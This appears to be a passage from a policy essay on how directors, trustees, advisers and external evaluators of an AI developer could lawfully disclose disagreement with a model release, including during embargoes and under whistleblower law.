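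Giving an overseer a right to object gives the company a reason to discourage her from using it. She would be safer if the company had to publish every overseer's answers to the same three questions before each major release. Then nobody would have to volunteer a complaint, and the public would notice if an answer were missing. The contract's protection against retaliation should cover these answers too.

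The promise should be narrower for directors, who need to be able to argue in private and change their minds. A board could authorise each director in advance to disclose how he voted on a release that the company's own staff had called dangerous, but nothing else about the meeting. Without that authorisation, disclosing his vote might breach his duty of loyalty. A listed company should publish all such statements itself so that every investor gets the news at the same time.

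None of the three statements helps if the overseer never learned that the evidence existed. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after noticing gaps in the data.

### What the five overseers could say

The developer in the example case should put the three statements into its contracts and a board resolution before it shows anyone the findings. Suppose the board then votes to release the model while the software flaw is unpatched.

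The director could disclose that he voted against the release. Both trustees could say that they disagree and would have waited, and could start replacing the directors who voted for it. They shouldn't give the unpatched flaw as their reason until the embargo ends. The adviser, if still involved, could withdraw a favourable opinion and say so, but couldn't tell the investor first.

The evaluator could publish her conclusion about the pathogen finding without the hazardous details. If a late export licence kept her from seeing the transcripts, she should say that the law delayed her access, because saying only that she was refused access would be unfair to the developer.

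If she thinks the danger is grave enough to report to the California attorney general, she should see a lawyer first, because SB 53 wouldn't protect her. Her first message should describe the danger in general terms and leave out the transcripts. The attorney general's staff can then arrange a secure way to receive them, or demand them from the developer.
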